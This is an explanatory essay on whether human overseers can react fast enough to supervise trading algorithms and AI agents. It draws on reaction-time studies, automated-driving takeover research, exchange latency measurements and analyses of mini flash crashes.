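# Can human vigilance keep pace with high-frequency trading and generative AI?

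## What it means for a person to keep pace with a machine

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning someone to watch it while it works and step in when it goes wrong. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room crews with reactors, traders with programs that buy and sell shares, and, in the last few years, office workers with software that writes text and code. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the job into monitoring and intervening, and describe a loop in which the overseer observes, thinks, acts, and then observes the result. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or milder, so assigning someone to the job is not enough.

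In finance, there is serious doubt that a person can keep pace at all. *Illusion of Control*, a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that human "cognitive and temporal limits" do not match the speed and autonomy of AI-driven markets, which leaves oversight "fragile and often illusory". The paper draws on cognitive science and on two trading disasters, the Flash Crash of 2010 and the collapse of the broker Knight Capital, and proposes that automated safeguards do most of the protective work.

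If the thesis is right, much law and company policy rests on a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to spot anomalies and override a system's output. But the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that some regulators consider a human check on each output an inadequate way to manage generative AI. Executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more.

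Those officials were thinking of generated text and similar output, but the disasters of 2010 and 2012 involved trading programs, an older kind of machine. The two kinds outpace people in different ways.

### Orders, algorithms and agents

An order is an instruction to buy or sell something, such as a share. *Types of Orders*, an investor-education page from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, distinguishes a market order, which goes through immediately at whatever price is on offer, from a limit order, which goes through only at a stated price or better. An investor who will pay no more than $10 for a share can place a limit order at $10, which goes through only if the share can be bought for $10 or less. Orders wait in a queue on an exchange, a marketplace now run by computer. The exchange matches buyers with sellers by price and timing, according to the American credit union Navy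 Federal. A trader can cancel an order while it waits, but once the exchange has matched it, the trade generally stands.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets details such as whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes systems that only forward orders to an exchange. High-frequency trading is a fast form of algorithmic trading in which computers place and cancel orders within millionths or thousandths of a second. Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response. The nearest human equivalent is reaction time, the time between a signal and the start of a person's response.

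A language model, by contrast, is a program that computes what text should come next from patterns in an enormous body of text. It is a form of generative AI, which also produces images, sound and computer code. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish chatbots from AI agents by the number of steps they take. A basic chatbot gives one output per query, while an agent uses a language model to carry out a series of actions with software tools, without a person specifying each one. Those actions can include deleting files or making payments. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent may already have taken a bad step by the time anyone reads about it.

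### In the loop and on the loop

Some of the clearest definitions of the human role come from the debate over robotic weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorts these weapons by what the person does. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human involvement. The report sensibly treats an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop when the operator's supervision is very limited.

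A trading program or AI agent with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each action. A slow person therefore wastes time and money but allows no harm, unless waiting is itself dangerous, as it is with an incoming missile. The drawback is that somebody must look at every action. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on without waiting for approval, and the person has to catch up with it.

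Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They trace it to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. *Illusion of Control* also treats high-frequency trading under the human-in-the-loop heading. But nobody can approve orders one by one at such speeds, so in the stricter sense a trader watching a high-frequency program is at best on the loop.

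Putting someone in the loop also does not guarantee that the person decides anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe systems in which a human approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which they call a veneer of oversight on an automated process.

### The condition for a successful intervention

For someone on the loop, stopping a fault in time means fitting four delays into one window:

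time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the stop to take effect < time to harm

Time to harm runs from the start of the fault to irreversible damage. Time to notice starts from the same moment, so it includes any delay before the fault shows up on a screen. Time to decide covers both working out what has gone wrong and choosing a response. The last delay, before the response takes effect, is easy to forget. When a trader hits the stop button, the message still has to reach the exchange, and any trades the exchange matches in the meantime are completed.

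Nuclear engineers use a condition much like this one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, is a method for estimating how often people will fail at a safety task. The analyst starts with the time between an event, such as a reactor shutting down, and the point when action is "no longer beneficial", for instance because the core is already damaged. Subtracting the delay before the operators receive and acknowledge a cue gives the time available. The analyst compares this with the time required, which is the time to detect, understand and decide, plus the time to carry out the action. If the goal is a cooler reactor, carrying out the action includes the cooling as well as turning the valve, and the Commission's staff warn that the cooling typically takes much longer than starting it.

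These times vary. Most crews finish a task in about the same time, but a few take far longer, so the method treats both the time required and the time available as probability distributions. In one of its examples, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 (95 attempts in 100 would finish within 24 minutes), while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If the two times vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, the lopsided bell curves that the method takes as its base case, the crew runs out of time in roughly 0.3 percent of cases. Comparing only the averages, which are about ten minutes apart, would miss these cases, where a slow crew has a short window.

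Reversibility can also help a person keep pace, because it lengthens the time to harm, the right-hand side of the condition, without requiring anyone to act faster. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which a bank sometimes discovers only after the money has moved but still early enough to reverse the transaction.

The inequality assumes a working stop button and a person with permission to press it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, sets four conditions for a review that is more than a formality. The reviewer must have adequate evidence, enough time to judge it, permission to intervene and a way to change what happens next. Only the second is about time. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it, and that can happen at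 any speed.

### Noticing at all

So far we have assumed that the person eventually notices the fault. In practice, noticing is a matter of probability, and sometimes the person never notices. An average of reaction times leaves out these cases if it includes only people who responded.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for telling a meaningful signal from background noise. A watcher can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm. Someone who stops the system at every small irregularity will miss very little, but the unnecessary stops will be very expensive. Detection depends partly on the watcher's attention and training and partly on things the watcher can't control, such as whether the cue is visible and how long it stays on the screen. A watcher who sees the cue may still misread it.

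The nuclear method keeps this sort of failure apart from running out of time. It writes Pt for the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and Pc for the probability that people fail although they had enough time, because they did not detect the problem, misunderstood it, chose badly or fumbled the action. The overall probability of failure is then

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

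The intervention succeeds only if there is enough time and people notice the fault and handle it correctly. The crews above have a Pt of about 0.003. If they overlook or mishandle one fault in five, Pc is 0.2 and they fail about 20 percent of the time. Unlimited time would lower that by only about a fifth of a percentage point. But if the window shrinks from half an hour to ten seconds, Pt and P both rise to almost 1, however attentive the crew is.

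Pt and Pc are a little harder to separate in a control room than on paper. Pt assumes that people work at their normal pace, while errors they make because they feel rushed count toward Pc. An operator who skips the diagnosis to save a minute lowers Pt but raises Pc.

### Three ways to fail

Put together, the condition and the probability allow oversight to break down in three ways.

A person may be too slow to intervene, a problem Manheim and Homewood call a speed mismatch, in which harm occurs in less time than a human needs to understand and react. Their example is the fuel injection in a car engine, which is beyond live supervision, so engineers control it by setting strict limits in advance. In a hypothetical trading case, a faulty program starts selling shares far too cheaply and uses up its firm's capital in half a second. A trader who is watching the screen but needs one second to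 press the stop button would be too late to prevent any of the loss.

A person may also fail to keep pace because they have stopped watching, perhaps while still sitting in front of the screen. They can have plenty of time to respond and excellent reactions, but they are less likely to notice the problem. For example, a supervisor's payment system might run without an error for eleven months before a fault appears that will take twenty minutes to do any damage. The supervisor is thinking about lunch and doesn't read the one-line warning before it scrolls off the display.

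Finally, there may be more to check than time allows. The condition above covers one fault and one response, so a person could satisfy it for any single item and still be overwhelmed by the number of them. The workload is the rate of arrival multiplied by the time each item needs. If 60 documents arrive every hour and a proper check takes three minutes, each hour brings three hours of work, and one reviewer can check at most a third of the documents. A reviewer who picks that third at random can expect to catch at most a third of the errors, even without missing any in the documents checked. Picking the riskiest documents first would do better, if somebody can identify them without reading them all. In an invented example, an insurance clerk must approve 400 letters a day from a language model, and reading each one carefully takes five minutes. That is more than 33 hours of reading in an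 eight-hour shift, so the clerk, though quick and alert, signs most of the letters unread.

An approval requirement makes the machine wait for a slow reviewer, but it also makes overload more likely because everything has to pass through one person. Mitchell and colleagues see this with AI agents, which generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. The result is "approval fatigue," in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention to what they approve.

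## How long a person takes to notice, decide and act

Suppose a light on a trader's desk turns red. The trader's eye has to detect the light and send a signal to the brain. The trader then has to recognise that this light means trouble, choose what to do, and move a finger to press a button. These steps account for most of the time a person needs to stop a fault. Psychologists have been timing them since the nineteenth century, mostly by starting with the simplest possible task and then adding to it.

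### One signal, one button

A simple reaction task has one signal and one response, with almost nothing to recognise or choose. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) gave this kind of task to 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. A black-and-white bull's-eye flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and the participant clicked a mouse button as fast as possible, 120 times in all. The average was 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). That included 11 milliseconds for the screen to light up and about 7 for the mouse to register the click, so the participants took about 213.

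Reaction times differed little between participants, with a standard deviation of 27 milliseconds, so roughly two-thirds of people were within 27 milliseconds of the average. The same person's times varied rather more from one flash to the next, with a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds. Age added only 0.55 milliseconds per year, so the group in their early sixties was about 21 milliseconds slower than the group aged 18 to 24. Woods and colleagues estimated how long each participant took to detect the flash by subtracting the time they needed to press a button in a rapid tapping test from their reaction time. Detection took an average of 131 milliseconds and did not change with age, so older participants were slower because they took longer to press the button.

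Earlier computer-based studies reported average reaction times from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Some of that range probably reflects slow equipment, which can add as much as 100 milliseconds. Researchers can subtract this delay as measurement error, but it still slows the response of someone supervising a machine, because the fault continues while the screen updates.

People respond faster to sound than to light. *Assessment of Learning Styles and Reaction Times Among Health Care Students* (2026) reports averages of 152 milliseconds for sound and 200 for light among 120 students. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy comparison group took 211 milliseconds for sound and 250 for light. The two studies' times differ by 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the students' times vary suspiciously little from person to person, but in both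 studies people responded about 40 to 50 milliseconds faster to sound.

All of these conditions make people look quicker than they would be in real monitoring work. The participants in Rotorua had nothing else to do, and they knew that another flash would come within two seconds. The test lasted only about four minutes, yet their responses slowed by 9 milliseconds between the first 20 flashes and the last 20, a small example of what happens during a long watch. They also failed to respond in time to about 3 percent of the flashes, which the average of 231 milliseconds excludes.

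### Adding a choice

A companion paper, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), reports a test of 1,466 adults from the same community study. They pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for a blue F, an orange P or an orange F. Their average response time rose to 550 milliseconds. Subtracting each person's simple reaction time leaves 319 milliseconds for telling the letters apart and selecting a button.

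Participants pressed the wrong button about 6.5 percent of the time. They took about 527 milliseconds to respond to the orange F, which shares nothing with the target, but about 575 for letters that shared the target's colour or shape. Similarly, a supervisor would presumably take longer to recognise a fault that resembles normal activity. Age slowed people more when they had to choose, adding 2.8 milliseconds per year, or nearly 120 between the youngest and oldest groups. Each person's times also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 162 milliseconds from trial to trial, so someone who averages 550 will often take more than 700.

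More alternatives make the choice slower still, but each extra one costs less than the one before. This regularity is Hick's law, and *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives its usual modern form, here with the logarithm in base 2:

T = T₀ + a log₂ N

T is the average reaction time and N is the number of equally likely alternatives. T₀ is the time taken by steps that don't depend on N, such as sensing the signal and moving the finger, and a is the time added by each doubling of N. Hick used N + 1 because he counted the absence of a signal as another possibility, as *Information Theory and Cognition* explains. Some of his data came from an 1885 experiment by the German philosopher Merkel, in which people rested ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched a numeral.

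*Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* reports a pilot experiment with six young adults in which T₀ was 300 milliseconds and a was 31. With one possible button, log₂ 1 is 0, so the response takes 300 milliseconds. With eight, log₂ 8 is 3, so it takes 300 + 3 × 31 = 393 milliseconds. Going from eight buttons to sixteen adds only another 31 milliseconds.

The layout of the buttons mattered more than their number. When participants had to press the button opposite the lit one, the time added by each doubling of the alternatives (a) rose from 31 to 68 milliseconds. If the base time (T₀) stayed at 300 milliseconds, eight alternatives would then take 504 milliseconds, 111 more than with matching lights and buttons.

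Hick's law accounts for the number of possible answers, N, but not for how hard the question is. For two alternatives the example gives 331 milliseconds, far below the 550 that Woods and colleagues measured with two buttons. Their participants had to combine colour and shape to know which button was right, whereas a lit button requires no such step. The law also assumes that the person already knows the possible answers, and a trader facing a fault for the first time does not.

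### The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a study of market crashes, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) write that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They add that in many activities, the quickest anyone can notice a cue and physically react is about one second.

Johnson's later article, *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017), supports the one-second limit with a 2009 paper on reaction times in vehicles and a page of a 1995 book by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma. The 650-millisecond figure probably also comes from Saariluoma, from a test he published in 1984. *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) describes the test. Each position contained a white king and one black piece, and the player had to decide whether the king was in check. Only eight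 people took part, including one grandmaster, who needed about a third of the beginners' average time. Smith and colleagues built a computer simulation of the task. Its most experienced simulated players took 606 milliseconds, and the simulation as a whole came within 200 milliseconds of the human times, so 650 is at least plausible for this test.

If this is the source, the figure is less reliable than it sounds, because it comes from one player. Check means only that a piece is attacking the king, while checkmate means that the king also has no escape, which takes longer to establish on a full board. The timing also seems to include pressing the response button, since Smith and colleagues allow 200 milliseconds in their simulation for the initial reaction and the press, but Johnson and colleagues treat the 650 milliseconds as thinking time and add the movement to it. The figure is a reasonable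 rough estimate for an expert judging a tiny, familiar pattern, but it shouldn't be used as the speed at which an alert trader understands a screen full of prices.

### Taking over from an automated car

There is far more evidence on drivers of automated cars, whose position is much like that of a trader on the loop. The car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, and then a person has to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The times were measured from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, about five times as long as the two-button choice.

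The averages behind that number range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The slowest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they presumably felt little need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate how fast drivers can take over from how fast they feel they need to. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

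Some of the delay comes more from occupied hands than from distraction. Comparing conditions within the same studies, Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while reading or watching something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Closed eyes added about 1.2 seconds, and drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a warning they could only see than to one they could hear or feel, though each of these comparisons rests on five studies or fewer. Traffic added about half a second, and age had no consistent effect.

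Conditions in which drivers took longer on average also had a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82). Some drivers in those conditions were therefore very slow, and a safety margin based on the average would fail them first.

Touching the brake is only the start of regaining control. One earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' warning to take over successfully, and another put the figure at 10. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a separate review of 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause the worse driving, or dangerous situations may cause both the fast reactions and the crashes. The review also found that takeovers took 37 percent longer when requests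 were urgent, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues' result seems more reliable to the extent that it includes comparisons of short and long warnings within the same experiments.

### How fast traders respond to news

Most of the evidence on traders comes from the market as a whole, since exchange records usually do not show whether a person or a program placed an order. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market Efficiency in Real Time*, studied trading around two segments on the American business channel CNBC that reported analysts' views of particular shares. Prices began to respond within seconds of a share's first mention and fully reflected a positive report within a minute. Traders who bought within 15 seconds of a positive report in the midday segment made small profits, and 15 seconds is long enough for a person to hear a company's name, form an opinion and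 place an order.

A decade later, traders had much less time to act on news, at least for economic statistics. *Speed, Algorithmic Trading, and Market Quality around Macroeconomic News Announcements* (Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns, 2014) examined orders from 2009 to 2011 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A delay of 300 milliseconds or more significantly reduced the returns from trading on the announcements. The adults in New Zealand needed 550 milliseconds to sort four coloured letters, so a person would have taken more than 300 milliseconds just to read an unemployment figure and decide whether it was good or bad news. According to Johnson, trading programs receive and respond to information within microseconds, or millionths of a second.

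Neither study timed an individual trader. Johnson and colleagues looked for the human limit in price data. They sorted sudden price moves by duration and found that the statistical pattern of their sizes changed as durations fell below about a second, which they interpret as the point where people can no longer take part. For crashes, the change began at around 650 milliseconds, which they note matches the grandmaster's figure. The match adds very little evidence, given where that figure probably comes from. Johnson and colleagues also accept that other explanations may fit, and that choosing between them may require data on who made the trades. It is still believable that people can no longer take part somewhere below a second, but mainly because of the laboratory results.

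### What training, prediction and better displays can shorten

Practice does little to speed up the simplest reactions. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* found no improvement when people repeated the test, although a few other studies report small gains. Researchers disagree about whether practice can eliminate the extra time people take to react when they have more alternatives to choose from. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites an argument that this delay might vanish with vast amounts of practice, but also experiments in which a sizeable delay remained after 5,000 and even 15,000 trials.

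Recognition improves much more. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, showed 18 expert and 24 novice players six miniature chessboards and asked them to find the one where two pieces were attacking the king at once. The experts were much faster when the boards used ordinary chess symbols. When letters replaced the symbols, their lead shrank substantially, although the chess problems were the same. A trader with years at one display has probably gained a similar advantage, which would speed up recognition of familiar faults on that display. The trader would have no stored pattern for a new fault, and a redesigned screen may take away part of the advantage even for familiar ones.

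Rehearsing the response also helps. In one experiment, drivers took control more than a second faster the second time. A firm that has never practised shutting down its trading program is missing a similar gain.

People respond faster when they can anticipate an event. Drivers who could anticipate the request to take over responded about half a second faster. Even in the bull's-eye task, responses were about 28 milliseconds faster after the longest wait than after the shortest, probably because participants grew more certain that the next flash was due. But Woods and colleagues counted any click within 110 milliseconds of a flash as a false alarm, because nobody can see and respond that fast. A supervisor who similarly acts before seeing a problem stops a system that is working properly.

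People can also make the decision beforehand. A trader who has agreed to press stop whenever losses pass a million dollars has much less to decide in the moment, so the response is closer to a simple reaction. But software can usually apply a rule this clear, and will do so sooner than the trader.

Better displays save time mostly by reducing the need to search. In the 51-study review, takeover alerts were associated with times about 65 percent shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, with times about 15 percent shorter. An audible alarm helps someone who is looking elsewhere, and a stop button beside the warning avoids the kind of mismatch that more than doubled the time per choice in the Hick's law example.

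None of these measures removes the 150 to 200 milliseconds that a prepared person needs to respond to an expected signal, or shortens the delay between pressing the button and the exchange receiving the message. They can help substantially when a familiar fault allows a few seconds. When the fault is unfamiliar, pressing the button faster hardly helps, because people spend nearly all the time working out what is happening. The 20-minute median in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's control-room example is illustrative, not measured, but it is more than five thousand times as long as a simple reaction.

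| Task | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button at an expected sound | 150 to 210 milliseconds | Averages from two small studies |
| Press a button at an expected flash | 213 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues, 1,469 adults, corrected for equipment delay |
| Identify a letter and choose between two buttons | 550 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues, 1,466 adults |
| Judge whether a lone king is in check | About 650 milliseconds | Probably one grandmaster |
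| Take over from an automated car | 2.7 seconds, with averages from 0.7 to 20 | Zhang and colleagues, 129 studies |
| Regain control of a car after full distraction | 7 to 10 seconds | Judgements in two earlier reviews |
| Buy a share after a television report, early enough to profit | Up to 15 seconds | Busse and Green, market data |
| Diagnose and correct a fault in a control room | About 20 minutes | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrative example |

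## How fast trading algorithms act, and crashes that end within a second

In 2015, the fastest firms on the London Stock Exchange could respond to a change in the market within 29 microseconds. A person pressing a button when an expected flash appears takes about 213 milliseconds, more than seven thousand times as long. The London figure comes from *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), which used an unusually complete record of the exchange's traffic.

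### The path of an order

Suppose somebody buys the last shares on offer at £10, and another firm's program has a rule to place an order whenever that happens. The exchange sends private messages to the firms whose orders have just traded, and it publishes the new prices on a data feed. The program reads the feed, applies its rule and sends an order. The 29 microseconds run from when the private message leaves the exchange to when the new order arrives. Aquilina and colleagues attribute about 17 of them to the trader's reaction and about 12 to the feed, which is slower than a private message.

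The order then passes through several of the exchange's computers. A gateway checks that it is valid and within risk limits, and a sequencer merges the orders from all the gateways into one queue for each share. The matching engine takes orders from the queue one at a time and matches them, and other computers then report the result. This typically took the exchange about 150 microseconds, though one order in ten took about 300 or more.

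A full cycle, in which one program's order goes through and a rival program responds to the result, therefore took about 180 microseconds. Nearly 1,200 of these cycles would fit into one simple human reaction. If two faulty programs kept responding to each other's orders, they could trade a great deal before anyone pressed a stop button.

Distance adds to the delay. Johnson describes a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable that an American exchange installed in 2016 to slow traders down. It delays each signal by 350 microseconds. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) mentions a $300 million transatlantic cable that would cut the round trip to just under 60 milliseconds. A program in London that trades on American prices would wait about 30 milliseconds for those prices to arrive, roughly a thousand times as long as it needs to respond. Firms that trade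 on local news avoid most of this delay by paying to keep their computers beside the exchange's.

The computing can take even less time. In 2012 Johnson and colleagues mentioned a new chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, or billionths of a second. By 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, traders were measuring their races in microseconds and even nanoseconds, rather than the milliseconds of a decade earlier. The same researchers expect delays to differ between exchanges and change over time, so the 2015 London figures are probably slow by today's standards.

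### Racing for an old price

A few microseconds are worth paying for because they can decide who profits when news makes a price out of date. Suppose a seller has offered a share at £10.00 and a jump in a related market makes it worth £10.02. Until the seller cancels the offer, anyone can buy the share for 2p less than it is worth. The seller's program sends a cancellation while rival programs send orders to buy. They all receive the news at almost the same moment, and the exchange's matching engine handles one message at a time, so the outcome depends on which message arrives first. Economists call profiting from such out-of-date prices latency arbitrage.

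Ordinary market records show only the winner of a race, because a failed attempt leaves the list of waiting orders unchanged. Aquilina and colleagues instead used about 2.2 billion messages, including the replies sent to traders whose orders or cancellations came too late. The messages covered the shares of 350 large British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second participant also had to act too soon to have seen the result of the first one's attempt. This time limit was usually about 180 microseconds and never more than 500.

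The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The median gap was 46 microseconds and the average was 79. In about 4 percent of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first but lost because of small random differences in how long the gateways took. Races accounted for about 22 percent of the value of FTSE 100 trading, or 44 percent under the loosest definition, which allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds.

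A 213-millisecond human reaction is long enough for between 21,000 and 43,000 races of the most common length, end to end, or about 2,700 of average length. Races in any one share are nearly a minute apart, so the market is less busy than these figures suggest. A day's races in an average FTSE 100 share last 43 milliseconds in total, so a single human reaction lasts about as long as five trading days of races in that share.

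The average race is worth about £2, and the top six firms win 82 percent of them. Other investors pay for the races indirectly, because traders with standing offers charge a little more to cover their losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would lower this cost of trading by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets. That may be a good reason to change the rules of the market, but none of this is an emergency for a person watching a screen to stop. A crash is an emergency, and some crashes end almost as quickly as a race.

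### More than ten a day

Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for what researchers now call ultrafast extreme events, or mini flash crashes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike had to meet the same conditions in the upward direction. They found 18,520 events, an average of more than ten per trading day.

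Golub and colleagues give an example from October 2008, when Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately returned to their earlier price. Events in their own sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, less than the 550 milliseconds people needed to choose between two buttons. A trader who began to react at the first price change would usually still be deciding when the crash ended.

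The total depends heavily on the definition, which excludes falls that last two seconds and steep falls that a single upward tick interrupts too early. Among the events that qualified, about ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law well, meaning that doubling the size of a price move always divides its frequency by the same factor. The fit broke down once they included events shorter than about 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. They interpret this change as the point where people stop taking part. They suggest that the limit is lower for crashes because most traders own shares, and so respond to a sudden fall as fast as they physically can, whereas a sudden rise doesn't threaten them.

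Part of this change could come from the growing sample, because including shorter events adds thousands of cases, and tests of fit detect small departures from a power law more easily in large samples. Johnson and colleagues say that other statistical measures show the transition too. This supports the result but doesn't show who was trading.

They published a revised version in *Scientific Reports* in 2013. As quoted by Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, they kept the count and the selection rule, and argued that the speed of the events and their recovery make outside news an unlikely cause. Cartlidge and Cliff explain that for news to push a price down and straight back up, two opposite stories of about equal weight would have to arrive almost together, and this would have to happen thousands of times. This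 is a good argument against news as the cause, at least for the prices that bounced back, but it leaves several possible causes within the market.

### The crowding model

Johnson and colleagues favour crowding, in which too many traders follow the same few strategies. Their model has N traders, human or machine, who all watch the last m price moves, recorded simply as up or down. Each trader has a few strategies for responding to these histories, uses whichever has worked best recently, and stays out if none has worked well enough. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies in total, so the number of strategies per trader is

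η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than traders. Few traders act alike, and their orders largely cancel out. When η is below 1, traders have to share strategies, and whole groups of them buy or sell together without intending to. The typical size of a price swing, σ, then lies between

σ = N × √((1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / (3 × 2^(m+1)))

and a value √2 times as large. Without crowding it is approximately

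σ = √(N × (1 − N / 2^(m+1)))

When 1,000 traders in the model look back over three price moves, they share 16 strategies, about 60 traders to each, and the size of the swings (σ) is between 144 and 204 in the model's units. When they look back over twelve moves, they have 8,192 strategies and σ is about 30, so the shorter memory makes the swings five to seven times as large. Doubling the number of traders to 2,000 doubles the swings with the shorter memory, where many traders share each strategy, but increases them by only about 30 percent with the longer one.

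A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can't consult much history, so m is small. People take longer and act in more varied ways, partly because they can override their programs. This is plausible, but Johnson and colleagues assumed it without examining any real firm's programs. Their model also produces sudden falls that reverse by themselves, without news or outside help. Crowding could therefore cause events like those in the data, but a model can't establish that it did.

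Johnson's 2017 article gives an example of machines reacting to each other in a real market. During half a second of trading in the Canadian oil company Suncor, three batches of delayed price reports came out, each a few milliseconds before a new lurch in the price. Johnson attributes the lurches to programs that relied on the slower reports, treated each batch as a burst of new activity and responded with more orders. This explanation fits the timing well, but the example covers only half a second of trading in one share and was chosen to illustrate the idea.

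### What one large order can do

One of the crashes Johnson and colleagues describe lasted only 25 milliseconds, too short for anyone to respond while it was happening. A person could still have started such a crash, because a trader can spend a minute typing a sell order and the exchange's computers will complete the trades in an instant.

For example, suppose buyers are waiting to take 100 shares at $50.00, another 100 at $49.95, and so on in steps of five cents down to $49.50. Someone sends one order to sell 1,100 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange matches it with all eleven buyers in turn, and the price ticks down ten times, for a total fall of 1 percent. This meets every condition for an ultrafast crash, even though no second program is involved. If the buyers at $50.00 had wanted 1,100 shares, the price would not have moved.

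Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for this pattern in 5,529 events in S&P 500 stocks from 2007 and 2008. For each event they found the largest single jump in the best available price, which they attribute to one large order. That jump was at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of crashes and 60 percent of spikes. In 40 percent of crashes and 45 percent of spikes, it reached the 0.8 percent threshold by itself. They conclude that a human trader could have caused many of these events, without any feedback between fast programs.

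The records were accurate only to the second, which is very coarse for studying crashes this short, and a program can send a large order as easily as a person can. Single orders also cannot explain every crash. On 10 December 2008, eight crashes hit the shares of six energy companies within the same second. An order for one company's shares would not cause all eight, so somebody was probably trading several companies' shares at once, or several programs were responding to the same signal.

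Golub and colleagues explain why a large order might trade at much worse prices on one exchange when other exchanges have better ones. American rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, so an exchange that receives an ordinary order may have to send part of it elsewhere before completing the rest. Traders in a hurry can instead use intermarket sweep orders, which they send to all the relevant exchanges at once. These orders are large enough to buy or sell all the shares displayed at the best price on each exchange, so every exchange can fill its part without checking the others. Since the rules protect only the best price, the remainder can trade at much worse prices on one exchange even when the next-best price on another is better. In the Goldman Sachs crash, 57 of the 58 trades came from sweep orders.

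Golub and colleagues classified 5,140 events from four months with especially many crashes, September to November 2008 and May 2010. Sweep orders started 68 percent of them. Another 5 percent started when an exchange passed on part of an ordinary order, as the rules require, and the rest could not be classified. Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because crashes and spikes were about equally common, and a rule about falling prices could not explain both. But this objection doesn't apply to sweep orders, which can buy as well as sell.

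High-frequency traders may still have sent the sweep orders. Only brokers and traders with special access can send them, and Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders because the crashes are so fast and so large. They call this speculation, and they had no record of who sent the orders. Their explanation and the crowding model both allow for fast programs, and differ mainly on whether those programs amplify one another's orders.

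### Thin markets

An order moves a stock's price much further when few other orders are waiting. Braun and colleagues compared Goldman Sachs, which had 124 events in 2008, with Apple, which had nine. Goldman's list of waiting orders had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled, so the same size of order moved Goldman's price further.

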